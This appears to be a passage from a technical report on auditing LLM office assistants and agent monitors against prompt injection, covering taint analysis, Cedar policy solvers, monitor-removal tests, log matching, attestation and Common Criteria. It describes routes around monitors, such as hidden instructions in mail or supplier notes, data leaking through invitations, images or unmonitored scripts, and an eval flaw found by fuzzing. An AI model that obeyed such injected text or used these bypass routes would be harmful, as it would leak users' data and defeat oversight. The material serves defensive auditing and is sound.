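Static analysis examines code without running it. One form, taint analysis, marks data from chosen sources, follows it through the program and gives a warning if it reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink. In a web application, the source might be a form field and the sink a database query. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that agents need a different model, because the data passes from the prompt through the LLM to a tool. Nobody can trace a sentence through the LLM itself, so a cautious analysis, such as Agent Audit's, treats all its output as tainted.

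These tools mostly find ordinary software flaws, but such a flaw can let an attack get past the monitor. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a popular open-source agent. A search tool that was supposed to check permissions passed part of the search text to a Python function that runs text as code. Anyone who could send the agent a request could therefore run their own commands on its server. A policy that permitted the search tool would have allowed the attack.

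Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz to find flaws like this. It first extracts the chains of function calls that lead to a dangerous operation. An LLM then writes ordinary-looking requests meant to trigger such a chain, and AgentFuzz keeps revising the most promising ones until the operation runs the attacker's text. It found 34 previously unknown, exploitable flaws in 20 agents. AgentFuzz was about 33 times as precise as an earlier tool that relied on static analysis, which reads code without running it. Python programs often choose which function to call only while running, for example when the model names a tool, so static analysis raises false alarms and misses real flaws.

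Published detection rates depend heavily on the test. Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known flaws, with six false alarms, in a collection its own developers assembled. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten. But Agent Audit does not follow data from one function into another. Lv and colleagues ran three tools on Langflow, a program for building agents. Their own tool found 11 flaws, AgentFuzz found three and Agent Audit found none. They counted only flaws that someone could trigger in a running system, which favours tools that run attacks. Even so, an auditor should not treat a clean scan as evidence that the code is free of flaws.

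The list of sinks also needs checking, because a general scanner will miss the office assistant's most important sink, the function that sends mail, unless the auditor adds it. Such a function is harmless in most programs. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) proposes an analysis that also considers what each operation depends on and the security context in which it runs.

A supplier may offer code coverage, the share of the code that its tests executed, as evidence of thorough testing. *VeriGrey* (2026) explains that this is a weak measure for agents because tests can execute more branches of the code without covering more of the agent's behaviour. For example, a mail tool runs the same code whether it sends a greeting or a contract.

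### Putting a question to the policy

If the policy is in a language designed for analysis, the auditor can ask a solver whether any request at all would violate a stated rule. They need only the policy and its schema, which lists the types of data that a request can contain. Suppose the office assistant's monitor uses Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, and has this rule for mail:

```
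permit (principal, action == Action::"send_mail", resource)
when { context.recipientInside
       || context.originTrusted
       || context.confirmed };
```

The rule permits a mail if the recipient works for the company, if no untrusted content influenced the mail, or if the employee has confirmed the exact recipient and text. The auditor asks, "Can mail go to an outside address taken from untrusted content, without confirmation?" As a formula, the question is whether any request satisfies

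¬inside ∧ ¬trusted ∧ ¬confirmed ∧ (inside ∨ trusted ∨ confirmed)

No request can satisfy the formula, because each alternative in the brackets contradicts one of the conditions before them. If a developer adds a second rule permitting email to anyone in the contact list, the brackets gain "∨ inContacts". The solver then returns a counterexample: an unconfirmed email, prompted by untrusted content, to an outside address in the contact list.

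A person can work through four yes-or-no facts by hand, but a solver is useful when a policy has hundreds of rules about groups, amounts and file types. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how this works for Cedar. A compiler translates the policy into a formula, the solver searches for a request that satisfies it, and another program turns the solver's answer into a concrete example. On eight example applications, each question took less than 60 milliseconds, and the analysis found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

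The solver can also compare two versions of a policy, as in Progent. AWS gives the example of a discount rule that excluded limited-edition products. A developer adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the change looks like a restriction.

Some of these tools come with mathematical proofs, which *Cedar* (2024) says are possible because the language is deliberately limited in what it can express. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains the two main guarantees. If the analysis finds that a property holds, it holds for every possible request. If the analysis finds a violation, at least one real request causes it. The proofs cover the translation into formulas, but Torlak assumes that the solver is correct.

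In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) proved seven properties of a 1,673-line model of Cedar, including that it refuses any request that no rule permits and that a prohibition overrides every permission. The evidence for the 15,693-line production code, which makes the decisions in daily use, is weaker because they compared it with the model on millions of random inputs instead of proving it correct. The proofs uncovered four bugs and the testing another 21. The parser, which reads the text of the policies, has no model.

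Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, for example because the rule refers to a property that the file does not have. If the rule is a prohibition, Cedar may then allow the action it was meant to forbid. Cedar's validator catches such rules in advance, provided that the requests match the schema, so the auditor should check that the supplier runs it.

A proof about a policy does not show that the facts the policy receives are true. AWS distinguishes between a customer's status, which comes from a login token that the model cannot change, and the size of an order, which comes from the model's tool call. In the mail rule, "confirmed" has to come from the dialogue box that the employee clicked. If the model could supply it, the proof would still be valid, but an attacker could send mail anywhere.

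### Replacing the model with a program

Attack tests depend on finding text that makes the model follow injected instructions. An auditor can avoid the need for such text by replacing the model with a short program that requests forbidden actions. The result then depends only on the software around the model. The auditor needs a copy of the system with test data and a way to connect the program in the model's place.

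Which model the auditor replaces with a program depends on the design. An ordinary agent with a monitor has only one model to replace. In CaMeL, the auditor replaces only the quarantined model, which reads the mail. The replacement program should return every kind of answer that the interpreter accepts, including absurd amounts.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model of this kind, which tried every attack in their collection with every variation of the arguments. It carried out a severe action, such as changing the settings of industrial equipment, in 62% of runs when the monitor used simple argument checks and in 8% when the checks were hardened. A test with a real LLM had not shown this difference. When the larger of their two models was the agent, 21% of attacks got past the simple checks and 22% got past the hardened ones. The LLM did not vary the form of its arguments,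 so it never tried the tricks that the hardened checks are meant to stop.

Under the strictest monitor, the compromised model did something unauthorised in 23% of runs, but never anything severe. In those runs it misused permitted actions, for example by putting a phishing link in a permitted email.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, tested a gateway in a similar way. The gateway compares the model's description of an action, such as its purpose and destination, with facts that the server holds. They wrote 96 requests that contradicted those facts, and the gateway allowed none of them.

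A program tries only the requests its author thought of, and a human attacker is limited in the same way. But many systems have few enough tools and types of request that a program can cover them all. The method does not measure how often a real model would make a forbidden request, or check whether the model's summaries are true.

### Removing the monitor

A system can pass an attack test even if its monitor did nothing. When Aljumaily and colleagues combined their strictest monitor with a detector and marking of outside text, the larger model requested the attacker's action in none of 156 attacks, so the monitor was never tested. To find out whether the monitor stops an attack, the auditor repeats the test on the copy with the monitor switched off. If the forbidden action then succeeds, the monitor had been stopping it. If the action still fails, something else is blocking it or the test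 is faulty.

Ahn and Kim (2026) did this in *From Prompts to Contracts* with an agent that writes investment briefings. Its code blocks answers that recommend an investment or reveal internal records. No forbidden answers reached the reader with that code in place, but some did when they kept the same model and removed the code, leaving only instructions in the prompt. A separate filter also stopped the forbidden answers, but it refused so much that only 88 of 120 answers remained useful, compared with all 120 under the built-in code. The study did not involve prompt injection, but an auditor can use the same comparison for it.

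Ahn and Kim also broke answers on purpose to test the checks, and the checks detected the broken answers. They then ran the system with three different models, and the checks enforced by code held in all 270 runs. A supplier that expects to change models could give an auditor the same kind of evidence.

This method shows that the monitor blocks the requests in the test. It provides no evidence about requests that nobody tried.

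### Matching actions to decisions

The last method uses records of real operation. The auditor takes a list of completed actions from a source that the assistant does not control, such as the mail server, and looks for the monitor's decision on each one. Every outgoing email should have an earlier decision to allow it, with the same recipient and text, and any email without one got past the monitor.

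Many agents do not keep the records an auditor needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording, for every transfer of data, the source and its labels, the checks and their results, who approved the action, and how often the system has already used that approval. Without the last item, an assistant could use one confirmation to send ten emails. Zhu and Wang's gateway also records the result of each check, along with hashes of the facts behind it, so an auditor can repeat the decision later if the facts still exist.

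In Shah and Kathrotia's design, each record contains a hash of the one before it, which makes deletions and changes detectable. They assume that the operator cannot rewrite the whole store, but the operator may be the company being audited, so the auditor should regularly collect and keep the latest hash. They also leave two problems open: an attacker may steer the agent to a channel that nobody logs, or flood the log with events.

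Logs can reveal a bypass that every other method missed. A clean log shows only that every action recorded in the period it covers had a decision, and perhaps nobody attacked the system during that time.

### Auditing the office assistant

Suppose a bank hires an auditor to check two parts of the claim about the office assistant: that it is barred from disclosing information outside the company without confirmation, and that it is limited to 20 internal messages a day and cannot delete anything. The findings below are invented.

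The assistant has eight tools, and every call reaches the monitor with two labels, origin and recipient. The origin is "untrusted" if an outsider's text could have influenced the choice of the call or any of its arguments. The recipient is "outside" if anyone outside the company could receive the data in the call. For a search, the recipient is whoever runs the search service, since the search terms can contain confidential data.

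The auditor first identifies the paths into and out of the system. Outsiders' text can enter through mail, shared files, pasted text and stored notes. Data can leave through the tools or through the answer on the employee's screen, because an image in the answer can make the browser send data to an outside server. The supplier's diagram omits this second route, so the auditor adds it. The auditor then reads the code that removes images from answers and finds that the code covers every image format the screen can display.

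When checking permissions, the auditor finds that the assistant's mail credential also allows deletion. No tool deletes mail, but an attacker could use the permission by exploiting a flaw in the mail tool. The supplier issues a new credential without that permission. With all eight tools added as sinks, the taint analysis finds no call in the assistant's code that bypasses the monitor.

Eight tools, two origins and two classes of recipient make 32 cases. Before the test, the auditor and the supplier agree on the correct decision for each.

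| Tool | Trusted, inside | Trusted, outside | Untrusted, inside | Untrusted, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Search files | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Read calendar | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Save a note | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Send mail | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask employee |
| Share a file | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask employee |
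| Send an invitation | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask employee |
| Open a link | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

A program takes the model's place and makes all 32 requests. The monitor decides 31 correctly, but it allows an untrusted invitation to an outside guest without asking for confirmation. The developer had thought of invitations as calendar entries, but their description field can hold enough text to send someone a whole contract. The supplier corrects the rule, and the auditor repeats all 32 requests to check whether the correction has changed any other decision.

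No attack test could cover every possible text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The 32 requests cover every case only if the monitor's decision depends solely on the tool and the two labels. The auditor therefore uses a solver to check that no other condition in the policy can change a decision, apart from the employee's confirmation and the daily limit. The auditor also requests a tool that does not exist and sends a call without labels, and the monitor refuses both.

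With the monitor switched off, five of the 13 requests it had refused or referred to the employee take effect (the three messages and the two links). The other eight still fail because the code of the search and note tools provides no way to contact an outside service.

Finally, the auditor compares 30 days of mail server records with the monitor's decisions. Three emails have no matching decision. They came from a maintenance script that another team had written to resend failed messages from the assistant's account. The design review and the taint analysis had both missed the script because it was not part of the assistant's code. The supplier changes the script to send its mail through the monitor.

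### What the 32 cases leave out

The program in the test supplied the labels along with the requests, so the test cannot show that the real system labels text correctly. To check this, the auditor plants a recognisable sentence in each place where outsiders' text can enter, gets the assistant to use it, and checks which label reaches the monitor. Stored notes need particular care. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which systems merged an agent's memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, a merged note kept a claim but lost the restrictions its source had placed on its use. The label also has to come from the harness, because an attacker can write "source: employee" in an email.

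The code that sorts recipients into "inside" and "outside" needs its own tests. Some of the attack variants in Aljumaily and colleagues' study used an outside address made to resemble an internal one. If the code labels such an address "inside", the monitor applies the rules for inside recipients to an outside one.

Single requests also cannot test a limit on a running total. Cedar policies store nothing between requests, so other software has to count the day's messages and give the monitor the total. The auditor has the program request 21 internal messages in a row, and then 21 at once from several sessions. If each session reads the total before the others have updated it, the assistant may exceed the limit.

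An employee's confirmation can become outdated before the mail is sent. Zhu and Wang require their gateway to load the current facts and decide again before it executes an approved draft, though they have not tested this step. The auditor changes the text after the employee confirms it and checks that the mail does not go out.

The pattern of permitted actions can also reveal a secret, even if the monitor decides every request correctly. The auditor can look for these side channels by searching the design for actions that depend on confidential data, but none of the seven methods will find every one.

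In the 19 allowed cases, an attacker can still cause wrong figures and false summaries, and how often this happens depends on the model. The claim that attackers falsify at most 5% of summaries therefore needs an attack test. Attack tests are also worth running against the non-interference and containment claims, because a tester may find a route missing from the auditor's list.

| Method | Tendency | Rate | Non-interference | Containment |
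|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | No evidence | No evidence | Shows whether the listed paths pass the monitor | Shows whether the listed paths pass the limits |
| Permissions and routes | No evidence | No evidence | Finds routes around the monitor | Shows the most the assistant could reach |
| Code analysis | No evidence | No evidence | Finds flaws but cannot rule them out | Finds flaws but cannot rule them out |
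| Policy analysis | No evidence | No evidence | Proves that the rules forbid an action, if the facts they receive are correct | Proves limits on single actions, but not on totals that other software counts |
| Model replaced by a program | No evidence | No evidence | Can cover every case if the cases are few | Shows the worst harm among the requests tried |
| Monitor removed | Shows how the model behaves alone, if attacks continue | Separates the model's resistance from the monitor's | Shows that the monitor does the blocking | Shows that the limits do the blocking |
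| Logs | Weak evidence from past use | No reliable rate, since most attacks are unknown | One unmatched action reveals a bypass | Can show that the assistant exceeded a limit |
| Attack testing | **Needed** | **Needed** | Can refute the claim and find missed paths | Can refute the claim; **needed** for harm through false text |

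## Auditor access, independence, and systems that change after the audit

An auditor can run attack tests with an ordinary customer account, but needs the supplier's cooperation to read the policy or replace the model with a program. Suppliers have reasons to refuse. Even with full cooperation, the auditor's findings apply only to the system as it was at the time of the audit, and the supplier may change it later.

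### What each level of access allows

The table shows what an auditor of the office assistant can conclude from four levels of access.

| The auditor has | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An account for sending queries | How often the tested attacks succeed; one success can refute a non-interference claim | Whether the monitor stopped the failed attacks or the model ignored them |
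| Documents | What the supplier meant to build, and whether that design would support the claim | Whether anyone built it that way |
| Source code and configuration | Whether the known paths pass the monitor, and what the policy forbids | Whether customers' systems run this code with these settings |
| A full test copy | What the monitor does when a program replaces the model, and what gets through without the monitor | Whether the copy matches the system customers use |

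*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors cannot test a system rigorously through queries alone. Because nobody can try every input, testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures. They also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

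Casper and colleagues also recommend white-box access, to the model's weights and internal values, and outside-the-box access, to source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. The case for white-box access is weaker for prompt injection. It mainly helps auditors build stronger attacks, but the 2025 study that broke twelve defences found attacks based on a model's internal values unreliable. Source code and configuration matter more, because a claim that the office assistant cannot send a file to a stranger depends on the monitor, not the weights.

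Auditors still need to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for any audit because they provide evidence about the system itself, while a document may describe a system that is not in use.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have resisted giving auditors deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its AI law, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for a success rate, since an auditor can only measure that by running the system, but it is wrong for a non-interference claim, which tests alone cannot establish.

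Leaks are a more serious worry. An auditor who copies a model's weights could give them to a competitor or a criminal, and auditors who work for several rival companies may carry information between them. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers reduce the risk by letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, having them work in a secure room on the developer's premises, or binding them with confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. On-site inspection has a precedent in nuclear oversight, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

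An audit of the office assistant raises fewer of these problems. The auditor needs access to the monitor, the policy, the tools and the settings, but not the weights. The claim under audit already assumes an attacker who knows the design. If a supplier objects that a leaked design would help attackers, it is relying on secrecy and can support only a weaker claim than the one it advertises. Passwords, signing keys and unrepaired flaws must still stay secret.

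Some developers have voluntarily given outsiders deeper access. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) access to prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and its internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifier for detecting jailbreaks. UK AISI wrote that its evaluations benefited from this access. However, OpenAI's arrangement concerned biological misuse, and a bank that buys an office assistant has less bargaining power than a government.

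*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. For the office assistant, an auditor who is not allowed to see the policy would report the disclosure claim as unsupported, even if every attack had failed.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Access determines how much evidence the auditor sees, but the supplier may have produced or altered that evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

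| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | How far the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same model version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | Not at all: it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The agent cannot edit it, but the operator or provider can: ordinary logs |
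| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody can alter it unnoticed after it enters the log: signed records with outside witnesses |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No component that learned from data, and no common source of records | The provider cannot invent it beforehand either: records from attested hardware |

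The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because an adversary needs only one weakness to get an undeserved good report: an auditor it controls, a blind spot that both systems share, or a log it can rewrite. If a supplier does not disclose what its system is built from, the audit cannot score above 1 on shared components.

Shared components matter because two similar models tend to miss the same things. Suppose that the agent and the auditing model each miss a fault with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

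p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, two reviewers both miss 1% of faults if their errors are independent and 10% if their errors are perfectly correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families whose verdicts were worth about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, and two reviewers with that correlation would both miss about 5% of faults. The judges were rating text, not auditing, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

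In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, a company audits an agent that checks invoices. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning. The company's internal audit team then checks the work with a second agent from the same model family, which the hidden instruction is likely to fool too. The team also relies on the provider's logs and, however careful it is, cannot tell if an operator has rewritten them. This audit scores 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that using the second agent would lead to reports of only 5.9% of the hidden instructions that the first agent missed, but they based this figure on assumed values that nobody has measured.

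Readers need all three grades because the single grade can be misleading. In the same model, an internal team with unrelated tools and attested records scores 1 but still detects slightly more, in the worst case, than an outside firm that scores 2 on every scale.

The bank's audit of the office assistant, described in the previous section, would receive uneven grades. The bank appointed and paid the auditor, which scores 3 if the bank's contract with the supplier gives the auditor an enforceable right of access. The solver and the program that replaced the model share no learned component with the assistant. But the monitor's decisions came from a log that the supplier could rewrite, so the log scores 1, as does any conclusion based on it.

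### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. It measures how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusions. Their work comes from AVERI, which Brundage describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that mainly aims to make such audits possible rather than carry them out.

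| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal information | Obvious gaps and basic failures of safeguards | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's inside, internal documents, interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting, practice that departs from policy | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
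| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, several separate teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

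Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are for large developers, so an audit of one product with eight tools should cost less.

The levels do not translate directly into claims about prompt injection. An AAL-1 auditor can turn some safeguards on and off but may never see a monitor's code, so the result would mostly support a claim about success rates. At AAL-2, auditors can remove and examine every safeguard, which is closer to what the bank's auditor did. They also compare the statistical behaviour of the audited and deployed models to check whether the company sold a different model from the one it tested.

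### Which findings lapse after a change

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases as they happen, and leave settings that change daily to automatic monitoring. They acknowledge that nobody agrees yet on how large a change should require a new audit. (Whether a change is a "substantial modification" under European law is a separate question.)

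Whether a finding about prompt injection still holds after the system changes depends on what the finding was based on. An attack success rate depends on the model and everything in its input, while a design finding depends on the monitor, the labels, the policy and the list of paths.

| Change | Attack success rate | Design finding |
|---|---|---|
| The host replaces the model | Lapses | Stands, unless the model writes rules or labels, or the new one comes with tools of its own |
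| The supplier adds a tool | Lapses, because the tool's description enters the model's input | Lapses for the new tool and for any total it affects |
| The supplier loosens the policy | Lapses for the actions that the policy now permits | Lapses for the same actions |
| The supplier edits the system prompt | Lapses | Stands |
| Attackers invent a new technique | Becomes a poor guide, although the system has not changed | Stands, unless the technique uses a path missing from the list |

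A lapsed finding may still be true. A new model may resist attacks better than the old one, but nobody knows until someone tests it. Tightening a policy can also invalidate a result. The disclosure finding still holds, but the assistant may no longer complete 90% of ordinary tasks.

Replacement of the model is the hardest change to notice, because the supplier often rents the model from another company. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define what the customer needs, which they call service integrity. If M\* is the model in the contract, S is whatever actually answers, and D measures how far apart their distributions of answers are, then for every input x in the agreed workload

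D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

The bill also has to match the published prices. A customer who buys access through a reseller cannot verify which model answers without some additional mechanism. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. A customer can send the same questions every week and look for a shift in the answers, but a small change may not show up.

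### Tying a finding to the running system

An auditor who has read the monitor's code still needs to know that the same code is making decisions a month later. Three techniques together can provide most of that assurance. For the office assistant, they would work as follows:

1. The supplier builds the monitor from the code the auditor read and signs the result. The auditor computes a hash of the program, its policy and its settings, and prints it in the report.
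2. The monitor starts in an enclave, a part of a processor that shields a program from the operator of the machine. The processor computes the hash of what it has loaded and signs a statement containing it. This is remote attestation, because someone elsewhere can check the statement.
3. The statement also covers a key that exists only inside the enclave. The monitor signs each decision with this key, so a valid signature has to come from the attested program.
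4. The decisions go into a tamper-evident log, such as the hash chain in Shah and Kathrotia's design, and an outside witness regularly keeps a copy of the latest hash.
5. The bank's software compares the attested hash with the one in the audit report and checks the signatures and the log. If the hashes differ, it marks the design findings as lapsed.

Signed builds, attestation, and witnessed logs are each insufficient alone. A signed build shows who released a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that anyone is running it. Attestation shows what is running but keeps no history. A witnessed log protects decisions only once they are recorded, so without attestation the supplier could log invented ones.

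Together they still do not show that the monitor decides correctly. If the policy mistakenly allows outside invitations, the enclave will attest that policy anyway. The hash also covers only what someone included in it. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded, which attesting the package would not by itself have revealed. The hash therefore has to cover the rules in force while the monitor runs.

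A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification service that hashed web pages and found 74 responses that stopped at exactly its reading limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Such a hash is correct and could be signed and witnessed, but it may cover only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it leaves out. For the office assistant, even a perfect log of the monitor's decisions would have missed the maintenance script that sent mail without going through the monitor. Shah and Kathrotia's design for agent logs does not cover a compromised harness, because the harness could write false records from the start.

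The arrangement depends on the processor's maker and the witness, and researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves. It also suits a monitor better than a model, because the monitor is a small program that the supplier can run where it chooses, while someone else may host the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander also consider cryptographic proof of a large model's computations not yet ready for production. A supplier can therefore link a design finding to the running system more easily than it can link an attack success rate.

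In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) attest an agent's behaviour as well. Their system, for agents on shared supercomputers, binds a signed list of permitted files, tools and network addresses to each job. Every second, software on the machine sends a signed report of what the agent did, and a central program compares it with the list. The system detected all four kinds of attack in the test. A check every second can interrupt a long data transfer, but a single email would be sent before the report arrived. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the administrators or the signing keys.

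### A new calendar tool after three months

Suppose the bank's auditor approved release 4.2 of the office assistant, with the corrections described earlier. Three months later, the supplier issues release 4.3, which adds a ninth tool. The assistant could already read the calendar and send invitations, and the new tool lets it change existing appointments. The supplier has also added two sentences to the system prompt to explain the tool, but has not changed the model. The findings below are invented.

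On the first day, the bank's software receives an attested hash that differs from the one in the audit report, so it marks the design findings as lapsed. The bank turns off the new tool and calls the auditor back.

The auditor first checks that the code hashes of the eight old tools are unchanged, then uses a solver to confirm that the two policies give the same decision in all 32 old cases. The auditor also checks that no new path bypasses the monitor, and restores the disclosure finding for the old tools after a day's work.

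The new tool adds four cases, one for each combination of origin and recipient. The program that stands in for the model requests all four, and the monitor decides them correctly, asking the employee when untrusted content prompts a change that someone outside the company would see.

The labels are wrong, however. The code that sorts recipients into "inside" and "outside" looks for addresses in the tool call, but a call to change an appointment contains only the appointment's number. The code therefore labels the call "inside", even though the calendar server mails the new text to every guest. A stranger's email could get the assistant to paste a contract into the description of a meeting with an outside guest, and the server would send it to that guest without the employee's confirmation. The supplier changes the harness to look up the guest list before the monitor decides, and the auditor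 repeats the test with outside guests, including one who joins after the employee has confirmed the change.

The containment finding needs more work. The assistant may send at most 20 internal messages a day, but moving one meeting with 30 colleagues produces 30 notices, and the counter misses them all because the assistant never called the mail tool. The supplier changes the counter to include notices. The audited claim also states that the assistant deletes nothing, but replacing the text of an appointment destroys the old text. The supplier decides to keep every earlier version so that the employee can restore the old text.

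The finding that attackers falsified the summaries of 2 of 124 documents applies to release 4.2. Release 4.3 adds a tool description and lengthens the system prompt, and either change could affect how the model treats a hostile document. The auditor reruns the stored attacks on release 4.3, and they again falsify two summaries. This makes a large deterioration unlikely, but the attackers prepared those attacks for release 4.2. To renew the claim that the rate is at most 5%, the attackers have to practise on release 4.3 and then attack a fresh set of documents.

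The bank switches on the calendar tool once the auditor has confirmed the corrections. The revised report lists the new hashes and marks the figure for summaries as lapsed until the new test is complete.

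## How other safety and security regimes require evidence of design

The bank obtained evidence about the office assistant's design by negotiating for it. Makers of smart cards, medical devices and payment systems must routinely produce such evidence under a certification scheme, a statute and the card companies' rules, respectively.

### Process, outcome and design rules

A process rule requires a supplier to do something, such as assess risks before each release or answer every report of a flaw within 30 days. An outcome rule sets a result, such as an attack success rate of at most 1%, and lets the supplier choose how to achieve it. A design rule requires a structure, such as a check that every outgoing message must pass and that the model cannot alter. Many design rules accept a different structure if the supplier shows that it achieves the same aim.

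A supplier can follow every step of a prescribed process and still release an assistant that forwards contracts to strangers. A rule that requires a particular outcome avoids this problem if someone can measure the outcome and expect it to stay the same. A new car's stopping distance will be much the same next month, but the success rate of attacks on an assistant may change. A rule that requires a particular design does not depend on a measured rate, but it may hold suppliers to that design after engineers have found a better one.

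Common Criteria, the US medical device rules and the payment card rules all combine process and design requirements with attack tests. None sets a maximum attack success rate.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluator examines one version of a product against its security target, a document in which the supplier states what the product protects and how.

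At all but the lowest of seven levels, the supplier must also hand over a security architecture description. Under ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the part of the standard on assurance, the description has to cover four properties:

- Self-protection: untrusted users and programs cannot tamper with the security functions.
- Domain separation: the product gives each untrusted program its own area to work in, and none can reach into another's.
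- Non-bypassability: nobody can get around the security functions.
- Secure start-up: the protection also holds while the product is switching on.

These are close to Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards, and similar devices* (2021), which interprets the standard for smart card makers, makes the connection explicit. Earlier versions of Common Criteria listed domain separation and non-bypassability among the functions a product could claim. A product with both, and a suitable internal structure, had what engineers traditionally call a reference monitor.

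The description is a separate document because tests alone reveal little about these properties. A tester can check that a smart card refuses a wrong PIN by entering one. But ISO/IEC explains that self-protection and non-bypassability largely have no directly observable interface. No single test input can show that there is no other way to get past the card's protections. The description also saves work, because an evaluator who finds the architecture sound can concentrate on the parts that enforce security instead of having to examine the entire product.

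For systems that divide one computer into partitions, the *MILS Security Architecture Template* outlines such a description. For each partition, the developer lists the resources that belong only to it, its interfaces and its security functions. The developer then lists everything that several partitions share, followed by the mechanisms that keep the partitions apart.

Common Criteria requires attack testing as well as a description of the design. If a specific mechanism provides the protection, testers test that mechanism. If the structure alone provides it, the evaluator tests the product's behaviour as part of the vulnerability assessment. The Joint Interpretation Library strictly separates the developer's job of explaining how the design is meant to resist attack from the evaluator's job of independently determining whether it does. For example, a smart card's power consumption can reveal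 a secret key even when every command passes the proper checks. The developer has to describe the countermeasures against this side channel, and the evaluator has to find out whether they work.

The levels are called evaluation assurance levels (EALs), and each requires more than the one below it. The table follows their definitions in Common Criteria (2022). "Attack potential" is the standard's rating of how capable and well equipped an attacker is.

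| Level | Evidence about design | Attackers the product must resist | The standard's remarks on cost and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | A basic specification of functions and interfaces | No stated potential; the evaluator searches for publicly known flaws and tests | Possible without the developer's help, at minimal cost |
| EAL2 | Architecture description and basic design | Basic | Should not need much more money or time than good commercial practice |
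| EAL3 | A fuller design | Basic | No substantial re-engineering |
| EAL4 | Design of each module, and the implementation | Enhanced-basic | Probably the highest level that is economical for an existing product |
| EAL5 | Design in a standardised, semi-formal notation | Moderate | Modest extra cost if the developer plans for it from the start |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies | High | For high-risk uses that justify the cost |
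| EAL7 | Formal presentation of the high-level design as well | High | At present only for products with narrow security functions |

For a formal model, the developer writes selected policies in mathematical notation and shows that they do not contradict each other and that the product's specification corresponds to them. The requirement for an architecture description is the same from EAL2 to EAL7, but the description must be as detailed as the other design documents, so it becomes more detailed as they do.

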